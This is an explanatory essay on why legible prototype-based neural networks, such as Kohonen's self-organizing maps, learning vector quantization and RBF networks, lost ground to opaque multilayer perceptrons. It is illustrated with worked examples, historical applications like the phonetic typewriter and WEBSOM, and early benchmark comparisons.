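# Why legible neural network designs lost ground to opaque ones

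## What makes a neural network legible

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a set of numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers. In some of the many kinds that researchers built in the 1980s, a person could recognise what the stored numbers represented, because they formed typical examples of the data, such as a vowel or a letter. The best known of these were the self-organizing map (SOM) and learning vector quantization (LVQ), both the work of the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen, and the radial basis function (RBF) network. The stored numbers in a rival design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), had no evident meaning. The MLP's descendants, which include today's language models, now dominate machine learning.

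A network is legible when a person can directly inspect and understand its parts or how it reaches a decision. It is opaque when a person can observe its inputs and outputs but can't understand its parts. Opaque systems are usually called "black boxes", a term that Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Only the first kind is relevant here, because a company can also keep a legible model secret.

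### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 0 for large negative totals, 0.5 at zero, and close to 1 for large positive totals.

A neural network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data and the output layer holds the answer. Any layers in between are called "hidden", and neither the data nor the answer specifies what their units should stand for. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) points out that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world provides.

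Training means changing the weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output y with the correct answer t, and computes an error such as E = ½(y − t)². Backpropagation then works out how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. For a weight v that leads from a hidden unit with activity h to the output, the answer is

(y − t) · y(1 − y) · h.

For a weight one layer further back, which carries an input x into that hidden unit, it is

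(y − t) · y(1 − y) · v · h(1 − h) · x.

The second expression reuses the first two factors of the first. This reuse is the key to the method, because it lets a single backward sweep through the layers cover every weight. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to more examples. Nothing in the procedure favors hidden units that a person can interpret.

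### One problem, two networks

A prototype is a stored vector (a list of numbers) in the same space as the data, so it looks like an example. Suppose an engineer records the temperature and pressure of a pump, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The pump is healthy when both are low or both are high, and faulty when one is high and the other low. No straight line on a chart of temperature against pressure can separate the healthy readings from the faulty ones.

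Four labelled prototypes are enough to classify a pump as healthy or faulty from its temperature and pressure. The healthy prototypes are at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the faulty ones are at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and each new reading gets the label of the nearest prototype. A reading of (0.7, 0.3) is 0.14 from the faulty prototype at (0.8, 0.2) and at least 0.51 from the others, so it is labelled faulty. The reason fits in one sentence: "This looks like a typical hot pump with low pressure."

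An MLP with two hidden units can also do it. Write x₁ for temperature and x₂ for pressure, and let an output y near 1 mean a fault:

h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 14)

h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 26)

y = σ(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

For the same reading, h₁ is almost 1, h₂ is almost 0, and y is 0.99. The network represents a fault as a pattern across both hidden units, with h₁ on and h₂ off. Neither unit stands for a fault by itself. The unit h₁ is on for three of the four groups of readings, one of them healthy, and h₂ is on only when temperature and pressure are both high.

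The prototype network is easier to read than the MLP even though it stores more values. It has eight coordinates and four labels, while the MLP has nine numbers. With some patience, a person can work out from those nine numbers that the MLP reports a fault whenever temperature and pressure add up to between roughly 0.7 and 1.3. Both networks classify all four groups correctly, but they disagree in the gaps between groups. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, the two readings match and the nearest prototype is healthy, yet the MLP outputs 0.98, a confident fault. Anyone who had seen the prototypes could have predicted the prototype network's answer there, but predicting the MLP's requires arithmetic. The calculation takes about a minute with two inputs and is hopeless with several hundred inputs and hidden units.

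### Local and distributed codes

The prototypes form a local representation, in which each unit responds to one small region of the input space. The hidden units of the MLP form a distributed representation, in which many units jointly describe each input and each unit helps describe many inputs. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the contrast its standard form. They granted that the local scheme is "easy to understand", since the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. But they warned that someone who wires up such a network by hand may only think they understand it, if its behavior actually depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

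Their main objection to local codes was the number of units they need. If a square is divided into separate zones, with one unit for each, 100 units can distinguish ten positions along each side. The same precision in six dimensions takes a million units. In general, the accuracy of a local code grows only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. If the zones are instead large and overlapping, each input switches on many units at once, and accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), for n units with zones of radius r. Doubling the radius in six dimensions then makes the code as a whole 32 times as accurate, although each unit on its own gives a vaguer indication of the input.

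By the same analysis, wide zones help only when few things need representing at once and neighbouring inputs call for similar outputs. Under the second condition, the distributed code also helps the network generalize. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it automatically raises its estimate that gorillas do too, because the patterns for the two species share units. A network with one unit per species needs extra machinery to do this. This case for the less readable code was published in 1986, two years before the first papers on RBF networks.

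In practice there is no sharp line between the two codes. *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations* (Wettschereck and Dietterich, 1991) describes RBF networks trained to pronounce English words from a window of seven letters. The basic network had 250 hidden units, each with a "centre" that serves as its prototype. At the width used, a unit whose centre matches the input in none of the seven positions still responds at 6 per cent of full strength or more. All 250 units therefore contribute to every answer, so the code is only loosely local.

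### Three senses of legibility

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers used "interpretable" for different properties and seldom said which. One is decomposability, where each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Another is simulatability, where a person can take in the entire model at once or work through its calculations in reasonable time. Lipton noted that these may be two separate kinds of simulatability, since a decision tree, which classifies by a chain of simple tests, can be enormous even if the path any one case takes through it is short.

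The remaining tests of a network's legibility are whether a person can inspect a single unit, follow a single decision, and grasp the whole model. The four pump prototypes pass all three.

In a network with 5,000 prototypes of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a single unit is easy to inspect because it prints as a picture that a child could name. Following a decision is nearly as easy, since the program can show the new image beside the winning prototype, although the viewer has to trust the machine that none of the other 4,999 was closer. The network as a whole is harder to grasp than the nine-number pump network, because it holds 3.92 million numbers. Looking through the prototypes at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and the viewer would still not know where the border between the 4s and the 9s runs, because that depends on which prototypes adjoin one another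 in a space of 784 dimensions. Lipton likewise argued that long rule lists and deep decision trees, which are supposedly simple, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even inspecting a unit requires inputs that mean something to the reader. In 1989, Lee and Lippmann's *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* ran LVQ on spoken digits, with each sound coded as 22 cepstral coefficients, which summarise its spectrum. Each prototype was therefore a list of 22 numbers that few people could read. Wettschereck and Dietterich placed the centres of their basic RBF network by averaging clusters of similar examples, so a centre could contain fractions of several letters rather than a recognisable word.

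Lipton also asked whether anyone understands the training procedure, and the prototype designs had no general advantage on this point. *Theory and Applications of Neural Maps* (Villmann, Seiffert and Wismüller, 2004) reports that most of the mathematical results on how the SOM's training behaves hold only in one dimension.

### Whether anyone valued it at the time

The publications of the period only partly support the idea that people chose these designs because they could look inside them.

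Wettschereck and Dietterich give the clearest statement, listing three attractions of RBF networks: they approximate smooth functions very well, they learn quickly, and their centres are "interpretable as 'prototypes'". The rest of the paper is mostly about accuracy. The plain RBF network got 57.0 per cent of letters right, against 70.6 per cent for backpropagation, and a version that adjusted its centres during training reached 73.8 per cent. Wettschereck and Dietterich also plotted how widely the adjusted centres spread along each input, and saw that the letters in the middle of the window mattered most. They thus used the network's legibility to make sense of a training result, but they report no check on whether the adjusted centres still resembled typical examples.

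Other researchers promoted local representations, which make units readable, as a way to save computer time. Moody, in *Fast Learning in Multi-Resolution Hierarchies* (1988), favored them because they learned orders of magnitude faster than typical backpropagation, often with comparable accuracy on new data. Moody and Darken, in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units* (1989), attributed part of their networks' speed to the fact that only a few units respond to any given input.

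Likeness to the brain was a selling point for neural networks of every kind. Geoffrey Hinton's survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures* lists it first among the reasons to study them. Honkela (1999) also lists it first among the SOM's uses, with "statistical analysis and visualization" third. People who wanted visualization mostly wanted to see their data. An analyst who lays out customer records on a map wants to know which customers resemble each other, and may have no interest in auditing a decision.

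Lee and Lippmann objected in their comparison that researchers paid too much attention to backpropagation and to error rates, which seems to have set their paper apart from the imitative papers of its day. The two were therefore actively looking for other virtues.

One study compared eight classifiers, including LVQ, on training time, memory, classification time, ease of updating and even lines of program code, but not on legibility. In these tests, LVQ and backpropagation often took the longest to train.

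*Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994) reports on StatLog, a European project that tried about 20 methods on about 20 datasets. The book includes comprehensibility among its criteria, beside accuracy, speed and time to learn. It cites the Three Mile Island accident, where the human operators did not believe automatic devices that correctly recommended a shutdown. But it looks to decision trees and rules for readable results, and describes neural networks as having "no accompanying ability to make learned concepts transparent to the user". Its chapter on neural networks includes RBF networks, Kohonen's maps and LVQ, so it groups these prototype designs with the opaque ones.

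Doctors had more reason than most to want a readable model. In *Theoretical Interpretations and Applications of Radial Basis Function Networks*, Blanzieri (2003) reviewed medical uses of RBF networks, from heart traces to cancer screening, and found that all but one used the network as a substitute for an MLP. Blanzieri wrote the survey partly to tell medical readers that they could also interpret these networks as rules or as stored cases.

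Descriptions of prototype methods as interpretable by design are easier to find in later work. *The Coming of Age of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2021) describes LVQ and the SOM this way, at a time when European law had begun to call for explanations. The description is fair, but it is weak evidence about why anyone picked these designs in 1990. Published papers are biased evidence too, since an engineer who chose LVQ because the prototypes could be printed out may never have written that down. Still, it looks as if most users never weighed legibility against accuracy, rather than weighing the two and deciding that legibility mattered less.

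### From 1982 to 2026

Kohonen's first application for the self-organizing map was turning speech into text, according to *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map*. The latest entries in the timeline concern language models with legibility built in. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
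| 1982 | Kohonen publishes the SOM in journal form, after first reports in 1981 |
| 1986 | Rumelhart and colleagues publish their chapter on backpropagation, and Hinton and colleagues theirs on distributed representation |
| 1988–1989 | The first RBF networks appear; Lee and Lippmann test LVQ against backpropagation |
| 1994 | Michie and colleagues publish the StatLog results |
| 1995 | Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik publish the support vector machine in its standard form |
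| 2012 | A deep network trained by backpropagation wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2018 | Rudin argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions |
| 2020 | Pang Wei Koh and colleagues formalise the concept bottleneck model, which bases each prediction on concepts that people have named |
| 2023 | John Hewitt and colleagues introduce the Backpack language model, which gives each word several separate sense vectors |
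| 2025 | Chung-En Sun and colleagues bring concept bottlenecks to large language models |
| 2026 | Gao and colleagues survey language models built to be interpretable |

Legible designs may have lost ground for one or more of five reasons. Layered networks may have run faster on the available hardware, since their work is largely matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do fast. They may also have been easier to train, since one general method, backpropagation, adjusts every part of almost any layered network. Benchmarks, which rank methods by their score on a shared task, may have measured accuracy but not legibility. Researchers and companies may have gained more from a small rise in accuracy than from a model that someone could read. Finally, opaque networks may have been better at turning more data and computation into accuracy.

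## Kohonen's self-organizing maps

A self-organizing map is a set of prototypes on a flat grid. It learns from unlabelled data to place similar prototypes next to each other. Kohonen first wanted to explain how the brain develops orderly areas, such as the part of the auditory cortex where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring pitches. By the time he reviewed the method in *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013), it was used mainly for data analysis, and its main virtue was that it let people see their data. If opaque networks displaced any design that people had chosen for its readability, the self-organizing map is the most likely case.

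### How a map learns

Each node of the grid holds one prototype. For every input x, the program first finds the node whose prototype is closest to x. This is the best-matching unit, or winner. The program then moves each prototype mᵢ towards x:

mᵢ ← mᵢ + h(x − mᵢ), where h = α · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance on the grid between node i and the winner, α is the learning rate, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The winner moves by the fraction α, nodes beside it move by less, and distant nodes hardly move.

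This example uses the pump from the previous section and a map of four nodes in a row. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, a reading of (0.7, 0.3) changes the prototypes as follows.

| Node | Distance from the reading | Steps from the winner | Fraction moved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1 | 0.30 | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.35, 0.51) |
| B | 0.28 | 0 | 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.40) |
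| C | 0.41 | 1 | 0.30 | (0.80, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.58) |
| D | 0.63 | 2 | 0.07 | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.89, 0.86) |

Node B wins. A and C move the same fraction of the way toward the reading, although A is much farther from it, because only their grid distance from B matters. Moving the neighbors along with the winner puts the map in order. If the winner moved alone, the method would be ordinary vector quantization, which finds good prototypes but leaves them in no particular arrangement.

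The learning rate and the neighbourhood shrink during training. Kohonen advised starting σ at about half the grid's diameter and reducing it over roughly 1,000 steps, which settles the broad layout. Fine adjustment then takes about ten times as many steps. If σ falls to 0.5 in the example, A and C move by 14 per cent of the winner's fraction, and D by 0.03 per cent. Kohonen warned against letting σ reach zero, because the map would then be unable to stay in order.

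For practical work, Kohonen recommended a batch version, which has no learning rate to tune and is about ten times as fast. It assigns each data point to its nearest prototype, then replaces each prototype with the average of the data at its own node and the nodes around it. It repeats these two steps a few dozen times at most.

### Reading a trained map

The grid makes a large set of prototypes easier to understand by arranging them so that people can see groups. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) calls the SOM an interpretable clustering method because of this display.

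The simplest display is a component plane, a picture of the grid in which each node's colour shows the value of one variable in its prototype. The pump map would have one plane for temperature and one for pressure. By comparing them, an analyst can see which nodes combine high temperature with low pressure, and so where one kind of fault lies on the map. A map of thirty variables has thirty planes, and two that look alike suggest that their variables rise and fall together.

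A component plane doesn't show where one group ends and the next begins. The nodes are evenly spaced on the grid, so two neighbours look equally close whether their prototypes are nearly identical or very different. The U-matrix, which Alfred Ultsch devised, shows these boundaries by shading the space between neighbouring nodes according to the distance between their prototypes. Kohonen gives the example of a map of 3,661 stretches of human DNA left behind by ancient viruses. Dark borders divide it into three major groups, with lighter borders inside them. The map largely agreed with the known classification and also revealed a group of sequences new to biologists.

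A flat map of high-dimensional data cannot avoid some distortion. The four corners of a regular tetrahedron are all equally far from one another, for example, but no four points on a flat surface can be. Thrun and Ultsch (2020), in *Uncovering High-dimensional Structures of Projections from Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, point out that closeness in a two-dimensional picture need not reflect closeness in the data. The SOM also adds a distortion of its own. Villmann and colleagues explain that prototypes gather where data are plentiful, so a common type of item spreads over many nodes while a rare one may get a single node. The area a group covers on the map is therefore a poor guide to how varied the group is.

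The analyst's choices also affect the map, so a map that is very easy to read can still mislead. Different starting values can lead to different maps, and Kohonen and Honkela (2007), in *Kohonen network*, suggest trying several dozen random starts and keeping the map whose prototypes lie closest to the data on average. They concede that no simple rule exists for scaling the variables. If one is in degrees and another in euros, the analyst has to decide how much a degree counts against a euro.

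### The phonetic typewriter

Kohonen's best-known early application was a machine that typed what a person said. Many speech recognizers compared whole words with stored patterns, which suits Finnish badly because a Finnish word can take many endings. *Microprocessor Implementation of a Large Vocabulary Speech Recognizer and Phonetic Typewriter* (Kohonen, Torkkola and colleagues, 1987) instead described a system for Finnish and Japanese that recognized phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. Both languages can be written almost exactly as they sound, which made the job easier.

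About a hundred times a second, the system reduced the incoming sound to 15 numbers describing its spectrum and found the map node with the nearest prototype. Each node had a phoneme label, and when enough labels in a row agreed, the system recorded that phoneme. This method suited steady sounds such as vowels but not brief ones such as k, p and t, so the team trained additional maps on the transitions between sounds, which improved overall accuracy by six to seven per cent.

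The system got 75 to 90 per cent of the raw phonemes right, depending on the speaker and the vocabulary. It made some errors regularly, such as nearly always turning the Finnish word *hauki* (pike) into *haouki*. A second program corrected such errors with about 11,000 rules that it had derived from 5,000 spoken words, and the final text had 90 to 97 per cent of its letters right. In another mode, the system recognized 96 to 98 per cent of words from a fixed list of 1,000. It had to be adapted to each speaker, which took 100 sample words and 25 minutes on an IBM PC/AT.

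The map accounts for only part of these figures. Learning vector quantization, its supervised relative, had fine-tuned the prototypes, and the spelling rules removed up to 70 per cent of the remaining errors. The figures are also hard to judge by the standards of their time. According to *The "neural" phonetic typewriter*, the 1988 article on the system, its unlimited vocabulary ruled out a direct comparison with conventional word-based recognizers.

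Readability played some part in how Kohonen's group presented this work. In the title of a 1984 paper, they promised an "insightful representation" of the features of speech. But in 1987, Kohonen and colleagues argued that the machine was accurate, fast, flexible and cheap.

### WEBSOM and the patent map

The largest maps arranged documents by topic. In the WEBSOM project at the Helsinki University of Technology, a program counted the words in each document, gave more weight to the informative ones, and used the resulting list of numbers as the input to a map. A reader could click on a node to see the titles of its documents. On a map of 115,000 texts from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the articles on sharks lay some way from those on whales and dolphins, and the articles on whaling, harpoons and Eskimos lay farther on.

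The final version held 6,840,568 patent abstracts on 1,002,240 nodes. It took six weeks to compute, and Kohonen believed it was the largest self-organizing map ever built. Searches took a few seconds. When a user typed "laser surgery on the cornea", the program marked the twenty best-matching nodes on the map.

To reach this size, the group gave up prototypes that a person could read. The vocabulary had 43,222 words, far too many for the computers available, so the program multiplied each document's word counts by a fixed table of random numbers to reduce them to 500 values. This preserves the distances between documents fairly well, but each value is a random mixture of thousands of word counts that a person can't interpret. Users could understand a node only from the titles stored there and keywords that another program had picked out.

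An earlier version of WEBSOM was easier to follow. It used one map to sort words into categories according to the words that appeared around them, and a second map to arrange documents by how often they used each category. Anyone could look up the words in a category to see what it meant. Kohonen's own laboratory gave up this readable code for the random mixtures. *Self organization of a massive document collection*, by Kohonen, Kaski and colleagues, gives as reasons that the sorting of words was "more or less haphazard" and that the random mixtures classified documents more accurately. The mixtures also took far less computation.

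It is unclear how WEBSOM compared with other search methods. The group had spent two years on the software and could not build rival systems of the same size to test it against. They checked how well the map's groupings matched the official patent classes, but only to choose between versions of their own method.

### A learning rule without an objective

Most learning methods work by lowering a single number, called the objective, such as the error E in backpropagation. The standard SOM has no objective. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) cites a 1992 proof that none can exist when the inputs vary continuously.

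An obvious candidate for the objective is the sum of squared distances between each input and all the prototypes, with each distance weighted by the neighbourhood function. The training rule does not always follow the slope of this sum, because an input's winner can change during training. As the prototypes move, so do the borders between the regions where different nodes win. When an input crosses a border, it gets a new winner and every weight in its part of the sum changes at once, so the total can jump. If the winner has no neighbours, the total does not jump, because an input on the border is equally far from the two prototypes on either side. Cottrell and colleagues show that in this case the rule does follow the slope of the average squared distance.

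Tom Heskes found a small repair, which is to pick the node with the smallest neighbourhood-weighted sum of distances instead of the node with the closest prototype. The two sides of each border then contribute equally, so an objective exists. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) reports that maps modified in this way reproduce all the features of the original, whose rule is very close to theirs.

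Christopher Bishop, Markus Svensén and Christopher Williams developed the generative topographic mapping (GTM) in the 1990s. It starts from a regular grid of points on a flat square and a smooth function that bends the square into the space of the data. Each grid point becomes the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution, and training adjusts the function to make the observed data as likely as possible under the combined distributions. Because the function is smooth, neighbouring grid points stay close together, so the order comes from the model and doesn't depend on the details of training. However, the training procedure is more complicated than the SOM's.

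These repairs seem to have mattered more to theorists than to users. Kohonen wrote in 2013 that most applications still relied on the basic SOM, long after both alternatives had appeared. For the patent map, the group chose the original rule because it needed the least computation of the variants. The theory does have gaps. In more than one dimension, no ordered arrangement is certain to last once the algorithm reaches it, at least for continuous inputs. But missing proofs alone are unlikely to explain why the SOM lost ground, since engineers also trained multilayer networks for decades without any guarantee of finding the best weights.

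### Why maps did not become deep networks

The lack of an objective was a bigger handicap for anyone building a map into a larger system. Backpropagation has to trace the error back through every layer, but a map passes on only which node won. A slight change to a prototype usually leaves the winner unchanged and occasionally switches it to another node, so the slope that backpropagation needs is zero almost everywhere. Each map in a stack therefore has to learn without any information about what the next layer could use. The early WEBSOM was such a stack, with a word map feeding a document map, and a table of random numbers outperformed it.

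Maps also depend on distances between inputs, and for raw images those distances are nearly useless. Suppose a picture shows a black vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a white background, with black stored as 1 and white as 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the new picture differs from the original in 40 pixels, a Euclidean distance of about 6.3. A blank picture differs from the original in only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5, so by this measure it is closer to the original than the shifted line is.

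Kohonen advised users to turn images into features that barely change when the image is shifted, rotated or lit differently. People had to choose those features, often by rule of thumb. In the mid-1990s, Kohonen tried to learn them with the Adaptive-Subspace SOM, in which each node develops filters that respond the same way to a pattern and to its shifted or rotated copies. Deep networks later learned whole layers of features from images. Backpropagation fitted each layer to the task, and a basic map has no comparable way to learn which features of its input matter.

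Speed is a less convincing explanation for the maps' decline. Villmann and colleagues considered the maps well suited to parallel computers, because all the nodes sit in one layer and can do much of their work independently.

Kohonen eventually relaxed the rule that one prototype stands for each input. In the 2013 paper he describes an input as a weighted sum of several prototypes, with no negative weights, and reports that this is more accurate than a single winner. For large document collections, the sum usually involved less than one per cent of the nodes, which means fewer than 20 on a map of 2,000. This modest step from a local code towards a distributed one loses little legibility, since a person can still look at each prototype in the mixture and see how much it contributes.

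### What took over from the map

In visualization, the best-known successors are t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, and UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018. Both draw one dot for each item instead of sorting items into the cells of a grid. t-SNE gives each pair of items a probability that is higher the closer together they are, both in the original data and in the drawing, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots to keep linked items close together.

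The SOM is related to t-SNE. *A unified view on Self-Organizing Maps (SOMs) and Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (SNE)* (2022) derives the SOM's training rule from an objective that rewards prototypes for representing the data well and for matching neighbourhoods in the data to neighbourhoods on the grid. The second part resembles the objective of SNE, t-SNE's predecessor. The main difference is that a SOM keeps positions on the page fixed and adjusts its prototypes, while t-SNE keeps the data fixed and adjusts the positions.

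For visualizing data, the SOM lost ground to other visualization methods rather than to an opaque network, and these methods arguably give the reader less to check. A t-SNE plot has no prototypes to inspect, its axes have no meaning, and the gaps between its clusters don't reliably reflect real distances. But t-SNE gives every item its own dot and often separates groups more sharply. It also works on any list of numbers, and researchers have often used it to look at the hidden activity of deep networks. Thrun and Ultsch use a simplified SOM to check such plots, adding a U-matrix-style relief to a finished scatter plot to show which of its clusters exist in the original data.

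Opaque networks did take over the maps' other job, representing words and documents. The word map in the early WEBSOM grouped words that appeared in similar contexts. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, also used context, but it trained a small network to predict words from their neighbours. It gave each word an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, none of which has an evident meaning. Later language models produced embeddings for whole passages, which made it possible to search for documents by meaning. Other software could use these embeddings directly, without anyone having to read them. A position on a two-dimensional grid is easier for a person to read, but it carries much less information about a word.

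The publication record shows no sudden collapse. Kohonen's group had listed 7,768 papers that analysed, developed or applied the SOM by the end of 2005, an average of about 310 a year since 1981. By 2013 Kohonen put the total at over 10,000, which implies at least another 300 or so a year. These cumulative totals come from the method's own promoters and don't show whether the SOM kept its share of a fast-growing field, which it almost certainly did not. One sign of neglect is that the team behind Aalto University's *SOM Toolbox*, long a standard program for making maps, no longer works on it.

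### Where maps are still in use

In *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps*, Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion (2025) nevertheless describe the past decade of SOM research as active, with applications to debt crises, epidemiology, text sentiment and patrol routes for indoor drones. They also review new software, including IntraSOM, a Python library from 2023 that can train a map on data with missing values, which are common in real measurements.

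FlowSOM, a program that Sofie Van Gassen and colleagues published in 2015, trains a self-organizing map on protein levels measured in individual cells. A sample may contain hundreds of thousands of cells, each measured for a dozen or more proteins. The map assigns similar cells to the same node, and the program then merges the nodes into larger groups that a biologist can match to cell types. Because each variable is a named protein, the biologist can see which proteins distinguish one group from another.

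Astronomers use self-organizing maps to check their estimates of how far away galaxies are. A precise distance requires a galaxy's spectrum, which takes a lot of telescope time, so large surveys estimate distances from brightness in a few colour filters. In 2015 Daniel Masters and colleagues trained a map on these colours and marked the nodes for which astronomers already had spectra. The unmarked nodes showed which kinds of galaxy to observe next.

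In both fields the inputs are already meaningful measurements, so the map doesn't need to learn features. Labels are scarce or expensive, and specialists want to survey a whole collection before deciding what to examine. A classifier trained on the few available labels could not by itself show which parts of the collection nobody had examined. The map's nodes also serve as bins for counting cells or spectra, whereas a t-SNE plot has no ready-made bins.

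## Learning vector quantization and speech recognition

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) labels each new example by its nearest prototype, as the pump network did. Training moves the prototypes until those labels are usually right. Unlike the self-organizing map, LVQ does not arrange its prototypes in a grid. Kohonen introduced the method in the late 1980s and also used it to fine-tune the phonetic typewriter. Researchers soon compared it with multilayer perceptrons on the same data, which makes it a better test than the self-organizing map of whether legible networks declined because they made more mistakes. In the early comparisons, LVQ made about as many mistakes as its rivals or fewer.

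### Pulling and pushing prototypes

In LVQ1, the simplest version, the program takes a training example x, finds the nearest prototype m and moves it:

m ← m + α(x − m) if m has the right label

m ← m − α(x − m) if m has the wrong label

The learning rate α often starts at about 0.1 and shrinks during training, as in the self-organizing map.

LVQ2 leaves most examples alone. It acts only if the nearest prototype, w, has the wrong label, the next-closest class is the right one, and x lies in a narrow window around the midpoint between w and the nearest prototype of that right class, r. Then it moves both:

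r ← r + α(x − r)

w ← w − α(x − w)

Suppose a healthy pump has a reading of (0.60, 0.45). The nearest of the four prototypes from the first section represents faulty pumps, so the network misclassifies this one. The distances to the two nearest prototypes have a ratio of 0.79, and a typical window admits any ratio above 0.67, so LVQ2 also updates its prototypes. One step with α = 0.1 gives these results.

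| Prototype | Distance from the reading | Position after LVQ1 | Position after LVQ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, (0.80, 0.20) | 0.32 | (0.82, 0.175) | (0.82, 0.175) |
| Healthy, (0.80, 0.80) | 0.40 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.78, 0.765) |

After the LVQ2 step, the reading is 0.35 from the faulty prototype and 0.36 from the healthy one, so it is still misclassified, but a second step would correct this. LVQ1 would need three steps.

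The window matters when classes overlap, so that some errors are unavoidable. McDermott and Katagiri (1989), in *LVQ-Based Shift-Tolerant Phoneme Recognition*, explain it as a balance of errors. Suppose 30 healthy readings in the window fall on the faulty side of the border and 10 faulty readings on the healthy side. The program then makes 30 corrections that push the border one way and 10 that push it the other way. The border moves until the two kinds of error balance. This happens where healthy and faulty readings are equally common, and no nearby position gives fewer errors. De Sa and Ballard (1992), in *A Note on Learning Vector Quantization*, connect a variant of the rule to an algorithm that provably reaches the best border in a restricted case with two classes.

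### Reading a decision

A person can work out exactly how much each input contributed to a nearest-prototype decision, because a squared distance is a sum with one term for each input. For the misclassified pump, temperature adds 0.04 to the squared distance from either prototype. Pressure adds 0.0625 for the faulty prototype and 0.1225 for the healthy one. The network therefore classified the pump as faulty because its pressure of 0.45 is closer to the faulty prototype's 0.20 than to the healthy prototype's 0.80.

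An engineer can also see how to fix it. The network has no prototype for a warm, healthy pump at medium pressure, so the engineer could add one by hand. This would change the network's outputs only for inputs near the new prototype, whereas changing one weight of an MLP can alter its outputs for almost any input.

Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, count this kind of transparency as an advantage over MLPs and support vector machines, which they describe as black boxes. A support vector machine also stores some training examples, but these are borderline cases, whereas LVQ's prototypes, according to the review, are typical ones. The prototypes were typical in Kohonen's original design, but less so in the versions of LVQ that won contests.

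### The 1988 benchmark

Kohonen, Barna and Chrisley (1988), in *Statistical Pattern Recognition with Neural Networks*, compared LVQ with backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine. Their hard artificial task was to separate two clouds of random points with the same centre, one spread twice as widely as the other. In eight dimensions, the best possible border between the clouds is a sphere, and even that misclassifies 9.0 per cent of the points. LVQ misclassified 13.4 per cent and backpropagation 18.9 per cent. LVQ also trained much faster.

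The inventor of LVQ led this study, so its set-up is worth checking. By the paper's formulas, LVQ had 320 weights on the eight-dimensional task, enough for 40 prototypes, while the multilayer network had 90 weights.

A network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs has 90 weights. If the benchmark's MLP had this design, no amount of training could have solved the problem. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary, and enclosing a region takes at least three flat sides in a plane, four in ordinary space and nine in eight dimensions. With only eight hidden units, there is always a direction in which points far from the centre still count as members of the inner cloud. The benchmark therefore shows that 40 prototypes beat a very small MLP, but it provides little evidence of how a larger one would have performed.

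The speed result is harder to dismiss, because LVQ trained faster even though it had three and a half times as many weights. Faster training mattered a good deal on the computers of 1988.

### The contest over Japanese consonants

McDermott and Katagiri worked at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto where Alex Waibel and colleagues had just built the time-delay neural network. This multilayer speech network applied the same weights at successive moments of a recording, so it could recognize a sound even if it came slightly early or late. It gave McDermott and Katagiri a strong baseline that they had not built themselves.

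McDermott and Katagiri gave LVQ a similar tolerance. Each recorded sound consisted of 15 time slices with 16 frequency channels. The program moved a seven-slice window along the recording, producing nine overlapping patterns of 112 numbers each. For each pattern, it measured the distance to the nearest prototype of each consonant and converted it into a score. It then chose the consonant with the highest total score across the nine patterns.

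The table gives the percentage of test sounds that each system recognized, with the same recordings for training and testing.

| Sounds | LVQ2 | Time-delay network |
|---|---|---|
| b, d, g | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| p, t, k | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| m, n and syllabic n | 98.8 | 96.6 |
| s, sh, h, z | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| ch, ts | 100 | 100 |
| r, w, y | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| The five vowels | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| All 18 consonants together | 97.1 | 96.7 |

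On the full set of consonants, LVQ and the time-delay network differ by about a dozen sounds out of 3,061, which could be luck. LVQ's lead is clearly too large to be luck only on m, n and syllabic n. LVQ's best-known result, 97.7 per cent of all consonants recognized correctly, comes from a larger set of recordings on which the time-delay network was never tested, so it can't be used to compare the two.

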